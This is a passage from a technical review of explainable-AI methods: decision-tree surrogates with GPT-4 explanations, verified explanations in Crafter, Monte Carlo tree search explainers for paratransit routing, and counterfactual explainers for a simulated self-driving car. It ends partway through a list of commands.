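The researchers build the tree with DAgger, a standard imitation learning method. A tree trained only on recordings of the agent would eventually make a wrong move and reach a situation the recordings don't cover. DAgger lets the tree act, looks up what the policy would have done in the situations the tree reaches, adds those answers to the training data and retrains the tree. The paper describes its method as needing only observed states and actions, but DAgger also needs access to the policy to find out what it would do in new situations.

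The finished tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the site. For any state, the answers trace one path from the top of the tree to an action. A template turns each answer on the path into a short statement. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then receives the rules of the game, three worked examples, the statements and the action, and is asked to explain the action.

One of the worked examples concerns an engineer in room (0, 2), where the first number counts rooms eastward and the second counts them southward. The engineer moves east to room (1, 2). The path behind this move has 32 statements, including these:

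- The engineer is not in room (1, 1).
- The medic is not in room (2, 1).
- Room (3, 4) contains rubble.
- Room (2, 2) contains rubble.

Thirteen of the statements only rule out locations for the engineer, eleven concern rubble, five rule out locations for the medic, two concern victims, and one is that room (0, 3) is already explored. The explanation gives only the rubble in room (2, 2), two rooms away, as the reason the engineer is moving east. It adds that the engineer seems to be looking mainly for rubble to remove.

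A human expert who didn't know which behaviour had produced the move wrote that explanation for GPT-4 to imitate. The paper labels the behaviour Search, in which the engineer clears rubble only after visiting every room. The expert could be right if the engineer had already finished exploring, but a reader can't tell whether it had, because the path contains only one statement about exploration.

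*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier example, in which GPT-4 wrote the explanation. A medic moved east to room (3, 3), and GPT-4 explained that this brought it closer to the unexplored room (3, 4). When a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in room (2, 2), GPT-4 answered that either the observation had missed the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account, which might be a flaw in its decision-making. The second possibility was close, because the medic's policy was to explore all the rooms first.

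This kind of inference is risky, though. GPT-4 relied on the victim not appearing in the decision path, but a tree leaves out a fact whenever other facts are enough to predict the action, even if the policy used it.

### Where the tree can differ from the policy

Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes from random starting points to measure how often the tree chose the same action as the policy. The tree matched the medic on 88% of Search decisions and 87% of Rescue decisions, and the engineer on 83% and 96%. It matched the Fixed behaviour every time. It did worse in two other games, matching 78% of decisions in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent has to find a red ball among other objects. The researchers attribute part of the gap in search and rescue to memory, because the tree uses only the current state while the agent may be partway through a plan.

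When the tree and the policy disagree, the system gives no explanation. This avoids explaining a move the agent didn't make, but it leaves more than a fifth of Pac-Man's moves unexplained. Users may well be more curious about these moves than about the rest, because a simple imitation of the policy fails to predict them.

Even when the tree and the policy agree, they may have different reasons. The engineer has only five possible actions, so a tree can often choose the same one on different grounds. The path's five statements about the medic's location would look the same whether the engineer's policy takes the medic into account or the medic's position only correlated with certain moves in the training data.

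A statement on the path may not even affect the tree's choice of action, because the branch for the opposite answer may end in the same action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not model causes, and they stress in their first paper that the path contains rules the agent "may" have reasoned with. The prompt for GPT-4 omits this caution and calls the statements "directly related to why the agent chose its action". One could test whether the rubble in room (2, 2) mattered by deleting it and running the engineer's policy again.

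Researchers have measured in finer detail how well more recent surrogates match their agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules from the behaviour of trained agents, including robots in a simulated warehouse. They calculate an "activation rate" for each action, which measures how well the rules for that action fit what the agent does. A single overall percentage could hide that the rules predict one action well and another badly. But the activation rate measures agreement in behaviour, so it too cannot show whether the rules reflect the agent's reasons.

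Surrogate trees also need structured inputs, such as a list of rooms and their contents. Zhang and colleagues say that theirs cannot work from images, so the method can't be used for a policy that drives from a camera unless something else first converts the images into a list of facts.

### Where the sentence can differ from the tree

To find out what the path contributes, the researchers also had GPT-4 explain moves without it. In one version, GPT-4 got a sample of the agent's past decisions instead, and in another it got only the current observation and the action. An expert then checked 20 explanations for each combination of method, behaviour and type of situation.

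The most revealing situations were ambiguous ones, where the Search and Rescue strategies would lead to the same move now but different moves next. When the agent was following Search, 90% of the explanations based on the path identified its strategy. None of the others did, since GPT-4 assumed a rescuer would go straight for rubble and victims, even when given examples of past behaviour. This is good evidence that the path contains information about the agent's particular policy.

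The explanations were less reliable about details. In the same ambiguous Search situations, only 35% of the path-based explanations named the room the agent was heading for, compared with 85% for Rescue. An explanation could therefore be right that the engineer was exploring but wrong about where it was going.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, also counted how many of GPT-4's explanations contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. The rate was 0–15% when GPT-4 was given the decision-tree path, depending on the behaviour and situation, and 12–60% when it was given only the observation and the action. Adding sample decisions sometimes raised the rate. For the Fixed behaviour, it was 57% with them and 30% without.

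Some of this difference may come from the format. GPT-4 received the path as plain sentences, but in the other two versions it received the state of the rooms as rows of ones and zeros, because describing the whole site in words would have taken too much space. A language model can easily misread such rows, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the path from the benefit of reading ordinary English.

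Correct predictions don't guarantee a correct explanation either. After explaining a move, GPT-4 had to predict the agent's next one. Under the Fixed behaviour, it predicted 65% of next moves correctly when given the sample decisions, but its reasons for them were never right. When given the path, it predicted 40% correctly, and its reasons were right a quarter of the time. It detected that the agent kept moving north and south, but not that the agent was following a set pattern.

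### What people could predict and what they preferred

In the 2025 study, 29 participants watched an agent move around the site and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of being right were about 4 to 18 times as high with explanations based on the path as with no explanation, an explanation based on sample decisions, or the path written out by a template. (The ratios are matched to different alternatives in the main text and the appendix.) The study found no significant difference between explanations based on the path and those by a human expert, but only 16 pairs of answers differed, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

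The same participants predicted far better with the path-based explanations than with those based on sample decisions, but did not prefer them. They preferred the path-based explanations to the template's version, but liked the human expert's explanations more.

In an earlier study with more favourable results, 40 participants preferred path-based explanations to sample-based ones, and did not prefer the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. About half of the sample-based explanations contained something invented, but this had no detectable effect on how much people liked them. In the 2025 study, participants had to mark anything false or illogical, and their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. Some were knowingly rating plausibility. They said in interviews that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but that they liked it as much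 or more because it could have been true of some other agent.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance. Its system, SySLLM, summarises a whole policy instead of explaining one move. It records an agent playing, turns each observation and action into words, and has a language model describe the patterns. The agents played small grid puzzles and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the summaries to video highlights of the agent. But when participants had to pick out the agent that a summary described, the text gave no significant advantage on any of three questions (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025, *SySLLM*).

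Six researchers with experience of training agents also checked summaries of the puzzle agents. The summaries covered about 81% of the points the experts had made themselves, and the experts accepted about 82% of the summaries' points. They all rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". The experts had watched two-minute videos and had not examined the policies, so they could judge what the agents did but not why. One participant in the larger study praised a summary for explaining why an agent turned corners, although the language model's only information about that was a record of the agent's play. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, writes that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent.

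### Testing each claim on the policy

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) check explanations by running the policy. In their system, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation using several analysis tools. Some of these tools only estimate what mattered, for example by scoring each feature's contribution to the decision. FAX then splits the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the state and rerunning the policy, up to three times per claim. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or hedges those it can't settle.

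Suppose the draft claims that an agent in Crafter is making a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX counts this against the claim. The test has to be chosen sensibly, since an agent might make the pickaxe to get iron before it has found any. Debrief re-ran a simulated pilot's decisions similarly in 1994, but FAX uses a language model to choose the tests and explains neural network policies.

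The researchers trained three such networks to play Crafter with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question of one of four kinds. The table compares FAX with and without its verification step.

| Kind of question | Example | Without verification | FAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why does the agent make a pickaxe and not a sword? | 0.13 | 0.54 |
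| What if | Would its plan change if it knew where a diamond was? | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | When will it sleep? | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Plan | What will it do in future? | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| All scenarios | | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The unverified explanations were just as fluent and relevant, with ratings of 0.99 for both. To check whether FAX's gain came only from a second round of writing, Kim, Mun and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts and revise them without running any tests. The revised versions scored 0.18, no better than the drafts. FAX scored 0.40 in that comparison and beat the revised versions in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

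### What a score of 0.46 means

The score measures whether an explanation lets a reader predict the agent in states it has not yet faced. The reader is another language model, the evaluator. It takes the explanation and writes five predictions, each with a change to the state and the action that the agent should then take. The benchmark makes each change and runs the policy. If sₖ is the kth altered state and aₖ the predicted action, the score is

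F = (1/5) · Σ 1[π(sₖ) = aₖ]

where 1[…] equals one if the prediction is right and zero if it is wrong. Averaged over all scenarios and three runs, FAX scored 0.46, so a little under half of the predictions came true.

The share of true statements may differ from 46%, because the evaluator may draw several predictions from one statement and none from another. It can also draw a wrong prediction from a true statement. If an agent does collect wood when it runs low, the evaluator might empty its inventory and predict that it will collect wood, but the agent might flee from a zombie instead. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. When a smaller language model served as the evaluator, FAX's score fell to 0.28, although the explanations were no less true. FAX still came first, so the score is more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute measure.

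The evaluator bases the predictions on the explanation itself, so each explanation is tested differently. If an explanation says only that the agent drinks when it is thirsty and next to water, the evaluator will probably predict that behaviour and be right. A detailed account of how the agent works its way towards a diamond leads to harder predictions and more mistakes. An explanation can therefore be vague about most of what the agent does and still score well, as long as it is definite about something easy to predict.

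Kim, Mun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a separate rating for informativeness, on which FAX and the unverified version both scored 0.90. This is only weak reassurance, because they instructed the language model that gave the ratings to ignore whether an explanation was correct, and explanations written without consulting the policy still scored 0.85.

FAX may also have an advantage because its checks resemble the benchmark, which also alters states and runs the policy. If an explanation reports what happened after a particular change, the evaluator can repeat that result as its prediction. In a separate test on tables of data, the researchers gave such copied predictions less weight, but they describe no similar discount for Crafter. They also did not test the unverified system with an equal number of extra policy runs without restricting their use. No people took part,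 so it is unknown whether the explanations would help a human predict the agent's behavior.

The tests on tabular data show why the choice of policy matters for this kind of score. A language model with no access to the models being explained, which predicted outcomes such as diabetes and reoffending, scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. It could rely on general knowledge of what a sensible model would do. When the researchers removed each model's most important input and retrained it, FAX still scored about the same, 0.71, and the language model without access scored lower than that. GPT-4's explanations of the rescuers followed the same pattern. Without the path, they often fitted an agent that went straight for the rubble, but failed for one that explored first.

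## A route planner that explains its search

The decision tree that explained the search-and-rescue agents imitated their behavior, so it could choose the same moves for different reasons. Some planners build a search tree each time they make a decision, so an explainer can use the same tree the planner used.

Researchers have tried this mostly on paratransit, a curb-to-curb van service for people who cannot use ordinary buses, for example because of a disability. *An Online Approach to Solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem* (Wilbur, Kadir and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for the service in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which handles about 200 trip requests a day. The planner must assign each new request to a van without breaking the time limits promised to other passengers. The nearest van may be a bad choice if the trip would leave it in the wrong place for later requests. A dispatcher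 who sees the planner choose a different van will want to know why.

### How the search works

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good each choice is by simulating what might follow. Each node in the tree is a situation, such as where the vans are and which trips they have. Each branch is an action, such as giving the new passenger to the second van. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace the method to two papers from 2006 on playing Go, and break it into four steps that the program repeats as often as time allows:

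- Selection: start from the present situation and follow branches down the tree until reaching the edge of what the search has explored.
- Expansion: add a node for a situation that lies just beyond that edge.
- Simulation: play out the future from the new node, making quick and crude choices.
- Backing up: pass the result back to every node on the path and update their visit counts and average values.

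The Chattanooga planner draws its imagined future requests from a statistical model of past demand. During the simulation, it assigns each request to whichever van looks best at that moment.

Selection needs a rule for dividing a limited number of simulations among the actions. The usual one, called UCT, takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here s is the current situation, and Q(s, a) is the average result so far of the simulations that took action a in s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant C sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. If results lie between 0 and 1, √2 is a common starting value for C.

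The first term draws the search towards actions that have done well. The second is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more. When time runs out, the planner ignores the second term and takes the action with the highest Q.

### An example with three routes

Suppose the planner has run 150 simulations to choose among three routes. A route's value is the share of the day's remaining requests that the vans serve. The numbers in this example are invented.

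| Route | Simulations | Average value | Selection score (C = √2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 0.80 | 1.123 |
| B | 40 | 0.62 | 1.121 |
| C | 14 | 0.28 | 1.126 |

The planner would simulate route C next, because it has hardly tried that route, but if the search stops here, it chooses route A, which has the highest average.

A truthful answer to "why not route B?" would be that the vans served an average of 62% of later requests in the 40 simulations that began with B, and 80% in the 96 that began with A. The answer could also include that the planner tried B less often because B was doing worse, which makes B's average less certain. Saying that B takes a slower road, even if it does, would not truthfully explain the choice unless the simulations show that the slower road lowered B's average.

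### Logic and sentence templates

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) presents an explainer for a simplified version of this planner. In the original, vans can also swap passengers they have not yet picked up, which gives a fleet of five around 10²² possible actions. An and colleagues removed the swaps, so each van has at most one way to take a new request. This makes explanation much easier, because the question "Why not the green van?" now concerns one plan instead of an enormous number.

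The dispatcher fills in the blanks in a ready-made question, and the program turns the question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. In this language, A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one", while G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". The requirement that a passenger's pickup be on time, whatever happens, becomes

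AG( t_est ≤ t_p + t_a )

where t_est is the estimated pickup time, t_p is the time the passenger asked for and t_a is the delay allowed. The program checks the formula against the search tree. One late pickup anywhere in the tree makes the formula false, so a plain yes or no isn't very informative. The program therefore also records how often the plan breaks the requirement and by how much, and puts these figures into a sentence template.

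For a "why not" question, the planner first checks whether the other van would violate a hard constraint, such as seating capacity, and then compares efficiency. In one sample answer, the recommended van scores 192 and the alternative scores 35, with the explanation that the recommended van can serve more trips and is more punctual. Each score is a weighted combination of the share of requests served and two measures of punctuality, so a dispatcher can see which van scored higher but can't tell how much a point represents in requests served or punctuality.

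Some of the reasons in these answers come from the template, not the tree. In one sample answer, the average delay is 23 minutes and the "primary reason" is that the van will make about four other stops first. The program fills in the number four, but the claim that the stops are the main cause is fixed text. The procedure doesn't test whether the delay would disappear with fewer stops.

The percentages can also mislead. The same answer gives the share of late arrivals as about 10%, and another template presents such a share as a "chance" of delay. But the program calculates the share from the nodes that the search expanded. Because the search expands promising branches more than others, the share may differ from the actual chance of delay.

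### What 82 people thought of the answers

An and colleagues tested the explainer by showing 82 people five dispatching scenarios with the planner's choice in each. Participants rated the text answers and two other displays on a five-point scale. One display was a map of the vans and passengers that marked any broken rules, similar to what dispatchers normally see. The other was a diagram of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The text got the highest average in every scenario for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability.

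Participants found the tree diagram less understandable and less satisfying than the map, although about 60% of them knew at least the basics of Monte Carlo tree search. The diagram was the closest to the actual record of the decision, so publishing that record is not enough to explain the decision.

The text had an advantage in the comparison because no other display let people choose their own questions. Also, few participants resembled the intended users. The researchers recruited through mass emails and Slack messages at their institute, and 73% of participants were unfamiliar with paratransit.

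Participants' ratings give reason to doubt that such answers will produce well-founded trust. They also rated whether an answer "says how accurate the planning algorithm is", and the average for each kind of question was between 3.96 and 4.08 out of 5. But the sample answers only describe simulated futures and never compare a forecast with what later happened on the road, which would be needed to show that the planner is accurate.

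### Free questions with logic in between

Template answers are safe but clumsy. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025), on an explainer for board games, calls its own template sentences repetitive and too technical, and proposes having a language model rewrite them. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025), An, Wang and colleagues went further and used language models both to interpret questions and to write answers, so that dispatchers could ask in their own words.

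A language model first decides whether a question is about a particular decision or about the planner in general. For general questions, the system retrieves passages from 3,000 words of background notes. For questions about a decision, the model picks one of 26 predefined question types and translates the question into logic, guided by worked examples. Ordinary code then evaluates the logic on the search tree. Depending on the question, it reads a value from a single node, averages over many nodes or compares two branches. A language model turns the result into an answer.

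The researchers wrote 620 test questions, each with the correct logic and a reference answer, and ran each question three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, a trained classifier that checks a text for factual consistency, and BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference. The table gives the results for a single attempt.

| System | FactCC | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
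| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 with logic | 67.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 model alone | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4 model with logic | 72.1% | 88.5% |

The gains are large, but the paper does not specify how much of the search tree the models working alone received. If they received none of it, the comparison mainly shows that a model cannot describe a search without data from it.

Similarity to a reference answer is a better test here than it was for driving videos, because the search tree contains the correct evidence. It is still a loose test, since an answer can name the wrong van and be very similar to the reference.

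The logic also prevents errors only in the middle of the process. If the language model misreads a question about van 1 as one about van 3, the code will return a correct result for the wrong van. The researchers had the correct logic for every question, so they could have measured how often the model translated questions correctly, but they report only scores for the finished answers.

*LogiEx* (2026), the full version of this system, adds "what-if" questions that start a new search under conditions the user sets. It reports that practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives, and that its BERTScore was up to 7.9 times that of a plain language model. That multiple is so high largely because plain Llama 3.1 did badly in the earlier tests. When the models had three attempts, the logic raised Llama's score from 12.3% to 97.5%, but it raised the GPT-4 model's score by a factor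 of only 1.7, from 55.8% to 94.8%.

### A language model that reads the tree itself

The logic has to fit the problem, so if a transit agency changes its rules or adds a new kind of vehicle, an expert may have to rewrite the question types, variables and scoring functions. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works without this logic. The system saves the search tree, and a language model (Llama 3.3) works out which situation and action a question is about. If the tree has enough information about them, the model writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and risk estimates. If not, the planner first runs more simulations from the relevant node.

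They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid game, rather than transit. The player crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and often slides in a direction it did not choose. The test set had 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree. The language model identified the situation correctly for 20 questions and the type of question for 18, but the action for only 15. Confusing one action with another is therefore a real risk, at least in this system.

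The system judged correctly every time whether the tree held enough information, but this is not evidence of the language model's ability, because the step used handwritten rules with a person involved.

Lu and colleagues checked whether each finished answer mentioned the evidence it needed, such as the chosen action and the risks. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The researchers did not compare their explainer with another or run a user study, and they call the results preliminary.

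Their sample answer shows why mentioning the right evidence is not enough. When a user asks why the agent moved left, the answer correctly begins with the fact that left had the highest average value, −0.733. It then cites a high risk of 34.1% as the reason the agent rejected moving down. A few lines later, it lists the risk as 78.4% for moving down and 58.4% for moving left. If 34.1% were right, moving down would have been much safer than moving left, and the explanation would make no sense. Lu and colleagues criticize the answer for being long and omitting one of the possible moves, but do not mention the contradiction.

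The answer also gives risk as a separate reason, although the planner chooses by average value. Falling into a hole affects the choice only by lowering that average. The risk of moving right was 60.0%, hardly more than that of moving left, so "high risk" poorly explains why the agent preferred left over right.

### What the record makes possible

These mistakes are easy to find because the planner saves the numbers it used to decide. Unlike the driving network with its attention map, tree search ends by comparing a few stored averages. The explanations are post-hoc, but "A had the highest average" describes exactly how the planner chose, and a program can check it by looking up the numbers. The program could also compare every figure in Lu and colleagues' sample answer with the saved tree and reject the 34.1% or the 78.4%.

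Explaining why A had the highest average is harder. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, summarize the simulations below each option in terms a person would recognize. For the board game Connect Four, their program shows which winning lines become more likely after the recommended move than after the alternatives. A transit version could report that route B's simulations often left no van free in the evening. This would still be a correlation within the search tree. Removing the evening requests from the simulated days and rerunning the search would test whether they caused B's low average.

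Language models can get such causes wrong even when the decision procedure is explicit. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tested how well two language models explain the decisions of behaviour trees, which are structures of conditions and actions that programmers write to control robots. Both models consistently gave some reasons that were not causes, since changing the factors they named would not have changed the outcome. The smaller model did worse. The paper's own method, which searches for changes that do alter the decision, was also orders of magnitude faster.

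### Estimates that depend on luck

The averages in a search tree are estimates from samples, and an explanation can make them look firmer than they are. In the example with three routes, suppose that individual simulations vary with a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating them as independent, which is only roughly right, the gap between A and B has a standard error of

√(0.25²/96 + 0.25²/40) ≈ 0.05

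The actual gap of 0.18 is well beyond that. But if B had averaged 0.77, the gap would have been only 0.03, and the truthful answer to "why not B?" would be that the two routes looked about equally good and A happened to come out ahead. Listing A's advantages would then misrepresent the decision, even if they were all real.

Baier and Kaisers note that two runs of the same search on the same problem can build different trees and reach different decisions. A search can also neglect a good action for a long time because the first few simulations of that action went badly. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Kocsis and Szepesvári, who introduced UCT, proved that its estimates eventually converge. But a dispatcher has to answer the passenger long before then. Baier and Kaisers' templates account for this uncertainty with confidence intervals. For example, their program can report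 that one move seems best but that another "could very well be equal".

Wilbur and colleagues found one sampled day of requests too unreliable to plan with, so their Chattanooga planner builds many trees in parallel, each for a different sampled day, and averages the scores. A single tree therefore doesn't contain the whole decision. If an explainer used only one tree, the chosen van might have a lower score there than another van.

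The simulations also depend on assumptions about the world. Most of Wilbur and colleagues' experiments used travel times for freely flowing traffic. An explainer's report that a van was on time in 90% of such simulations would describe the planner's evidence accurately, but the passenger might still be late at rush hour.

### Evidence from after the decision

All three generations of explainer can extend the search to answer a question. This is useful because the search runs few simulations of options that look poor, and users often ask about those. But the extra simulations run after the planner has chosen, so they cannot be part of the reason for its choice.

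In the 2024 system, a user could ask to hear more about assigning a passenger to a different van. In the sample answer, the passenger arrived too early in 84% of 74 new scenarios, by about 33 minutes. This is useful to a dispatcher who is considering overruling the planner, and the answer makes clear that the scenarios are new. But it would be the wrong answer if the user had asked why the planner rejected that van, because the planner based that decision on whatever the original tree contained.

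The difference matters most when the planner has made a mistake. Suppose a dispatcher asks about route C, which averaged 0.28 over 14 simulations. The system runs 200 more, and the average rises to 0.85, higher than route A's. The planner should now switch to C, but it originally rejected C because the first 14 simulations went badly. If the new average replaces the old one in the tree, the tree no longer records that reason. If the average rises only to 0.60, A is still the better choice, and the explainer can cite the new average as a sensible reason for rejecting C, even though it played no part in the original decision.

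Lu and colleagues describe the extra simulations as a way to avoid explanations based on incomplete evidence. That is right for explaining whether a route is good, but an explanation of why the planner chose the route has to report the incomplete evidence, because the planner had no other evidence.

The system can answer both questions properly if it saves a copy of the original tree and labels anything it adds. In Baier and Kaisers' board-game program, some commands only explain a finished search, while another, "think about", makes the program spend more effort on a move the user suggests. The program then shows the expected lines of play from the original and extended searches side by side and tells the user whether the recommendation has changed.

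## A simulated car that explains a turn by replaying it differently

A search tree records only what the planner explored before it acted. An explainer can also find out what the decision depended on by returning to the moment before the action, simulating many different ways the traffic could develop, and checking when the agent still does the same thing. Researchers in Edinburgh have built two such explainers for a car in a driving simulator. The University of Edinburgh's *Trusting an autonomous vehicle to make the right decisions* (2024) describes their aim as letting a passenger ask about a manoeuvre and get a counterfactual explanation drawn from the car's own planning.

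The car's policy is a planner called IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning). It estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading by assuming that drivers act rationally, so if a car slows before a junction, its driver probably intends to turn there. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose among manoeuvres such as changing lanes or giving way. It scores the results by how long the car takes to reach its destination, whether it collides, and how sharply it accelerates or turns.

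*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) describes an early explainer for this planner, which swapped the car's action for another and reported what changed. In one scene, the vehicles started from slightly different positions than in the planner's original tests, so the explainer found a possible collision that had not come up in those tests.

### Rewinding the scene

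*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general explainer, CEMA. When a passenger asks about an action, CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before the action and simulates 100 continuations. In each one, it samples a destination and path for every other vehicle from IGP2's predictions, and the planner's search chooses what the car does. CEMA then records whether the car took the action and how the trip went.

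The planner sometimes considers a path so unlikely that 100 samples would never include it. CEMA therefore evens out the probabilities. If a vehicle has d possible paths and the planner gives one of them probability p, CEMA uses

p′ = (p + α) / (1 + dα)

with α = 0.1. Suppose the planner is 98% sure that a vehicle will turn right and gives two other paths 1% each. CEMA will sample the right turn 83% of the time and the others 8.5% each. The simulations therefore include more unusual traffic than the planner expected.

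The method for picking out causes comes from a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas. Lucas also worked on CEMA. According to the summary in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024), people imagine alternatives that are not too different from what happened and look for the factor that best tracks the outcome. A factor that is present exactly when the outcome occurs counts as a strong cause.

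### Measuring causes

CEMA gives two kinds of reason. One is about what the car gains by acting. For each part of the planner's score r, such as time to the destination, CEMA compares the average in simulations where the car took action a with the average in the rest:

Δr = E[r | a] − E[r | not a]

The part with the largest difference, positive or negative, becomes the reason.

The other kind is about what other vehicles do. CEMA describes each simulation with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than the car" or "vehicle 1 turns right", and fits a logistic regression that predicts from them whether the car takes the action:

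log( P(a) / (1 − P(a)) ) = b + Σ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ measures how strongly the feature goes with the action. In an invented example with a single feature, vehicle 1 slows down in 50 of 100 simulations, and the car changes lanes in 35 of those 50 but in only 20 of the other 50. The odds of a lane change are 35 to 15 when vehicle 1 slows and 20 to 30 when it does not. They differ by a factor of 3.5, so the weight is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. (The paper calls reasons of this kind "mechanistic", but they concern the movements of other vehicles and have nothing to do with the mechanistic faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define.)

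Both measures are correlations across simulations, and the first can mislead. Gyevnar and colleagues compare it to the average effect in a randomized trial, but a trial assigns treatments at random, while a planner changes lanes in response to traffic. Suppose vehicle 1 slows in some simulations, and the car changes lanes and arrives in 12 seconds, when staying behind vehicle 1 would have taken 15. In the others, the road stays clear, and the car keeps its lane and arrives in 11. The measure is then 12 − 11 = +1 second, which suggests that changing lanes lengthened the trip, although it actually saved three seconds. Forcing the car to try both maneuvers in the same traffic would avoid this error.

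### One lane change, from question to answer

In the simplest test scene, the car is in the right lane of a road with a junction ahead. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and slows down to turn right. The car's display shows that it plans to move left, and the passenger asks why.

CEMA does not interpret ordinary language, so the researchers write the question as a structured record that specifies the action, the tense and the type of question. CEMA then rewinds to just before the lane change to find out what the car gains by making it. Time to the destination differs most between the two groups of simulations, so the answer is "It will decrease the time to goal."

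The passenger then asks why changing lanes is faster. CEMA rewinds further, to before the car's previous action, so that vehicle 1 may or may not cut in. It analyses the periods before and after the planned lane change separately, because the same feature can have opposite effects in the two periods. The strongest features before the lane change are that vehicle 1 was faster than the car and moved right, while the strongest afterwards are that vehicle 1 is slower and decelerating. A grammar program turns the strongest of these into a sentence about vehicle 1 being slower. When the passenger asks why it will be slower, CEMA replies that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right.

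The passenger can also ask what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not changed lanes. CEMA finds a simulation in which that vehicle stayed in its lane, and answers that the car would have gone straight. Such answers may be especially useful. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) summarises research in which counterfactual explanations satisfied people more, and helped them predict a system better, than accounts of a chain of events did.

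### Four scenes, twenty vehicles and 200 raters

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes: this lane change, a right turn at a crossroads, a roundabout entry, and a merge into a queue of waiting cars. In each, the main causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations by the planner's developers. The developers' explanations are a better standard than an onlooker's guess, although they could still be wrong about a particular run.

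They also had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, explain the scenes from written descriptions. It gave the right causes for the lane change and the merge but failed on the other two scenes. At the crossroads, the car turns without giving way because it has inferred that the vehicle on its left is waiting to turn. ChatGPT's answer was that the car should have given way. Like GPT-4 when it explained the rescuers' actions without their decision paths, ChatGPT had only general knowledge to work from.

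CEMA's rankings were stable. It found the same main causes even with 20 vehicles in the lane-change scene, which gave it 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulations. When the researchers raised α until the other vehicles chose almost at random among their possible paths, the weights barely changed. They conclude that CEMA tolerates inaccurate predictions, but the test shows this for only one kind of inaccuracy. Smoothing changes how often each predicted path comes up, but it doesn't add behaviour that the planner failed to predict.

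For the human study, 54 people watched animations of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. The researchers selected 25 good explanations per scene and mixed them with five from CEMA. Another 200 people rated samples from the combined set on a scale of 1 to 5. For half of these raters, bold type marked CEMA's explanations as the car's own.

There was no significant overall difference between the ratings of CEMA's explanations and the human ones. The paper's text reports that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not marked as the car's, but the coefficients in its appendix indicate that CEMA had an advantage only when they were marked. For raters with no experience of automated driving, the coefficients imply average ratings of 3.09 for CEMA and 3.10 for people when unmarked, and 3.31 and 3.15 when marked.

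People who answered questions about trust after reading the explanations scored 0.11 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who answered beforehand. This small difference can't be attributed to CEMA, because everyone read human explanations too. People who liked CEMA's explanations reported more trust, but they may have rated the explanations more generously because they already trusted self-driving cars. The study also did not measure whether people knew when to trust a system and when not to, which is the goal in Gyevnar's summary of the project, rather than raising trust.

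### A language model that questions the simulator

CEMA needs someone to encode each question and to choose the features in advance. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, hand both jobs to a language model. Their system, AXIS, gives the model the passenger's question and a written record of the vehicles' positions, speeds and manoeuvres. The model then picks one of four commands:

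- `add` puts a new vehicle into the scene.
- `remove` takes a vehicle out from the start.
- `whatif` makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen time.
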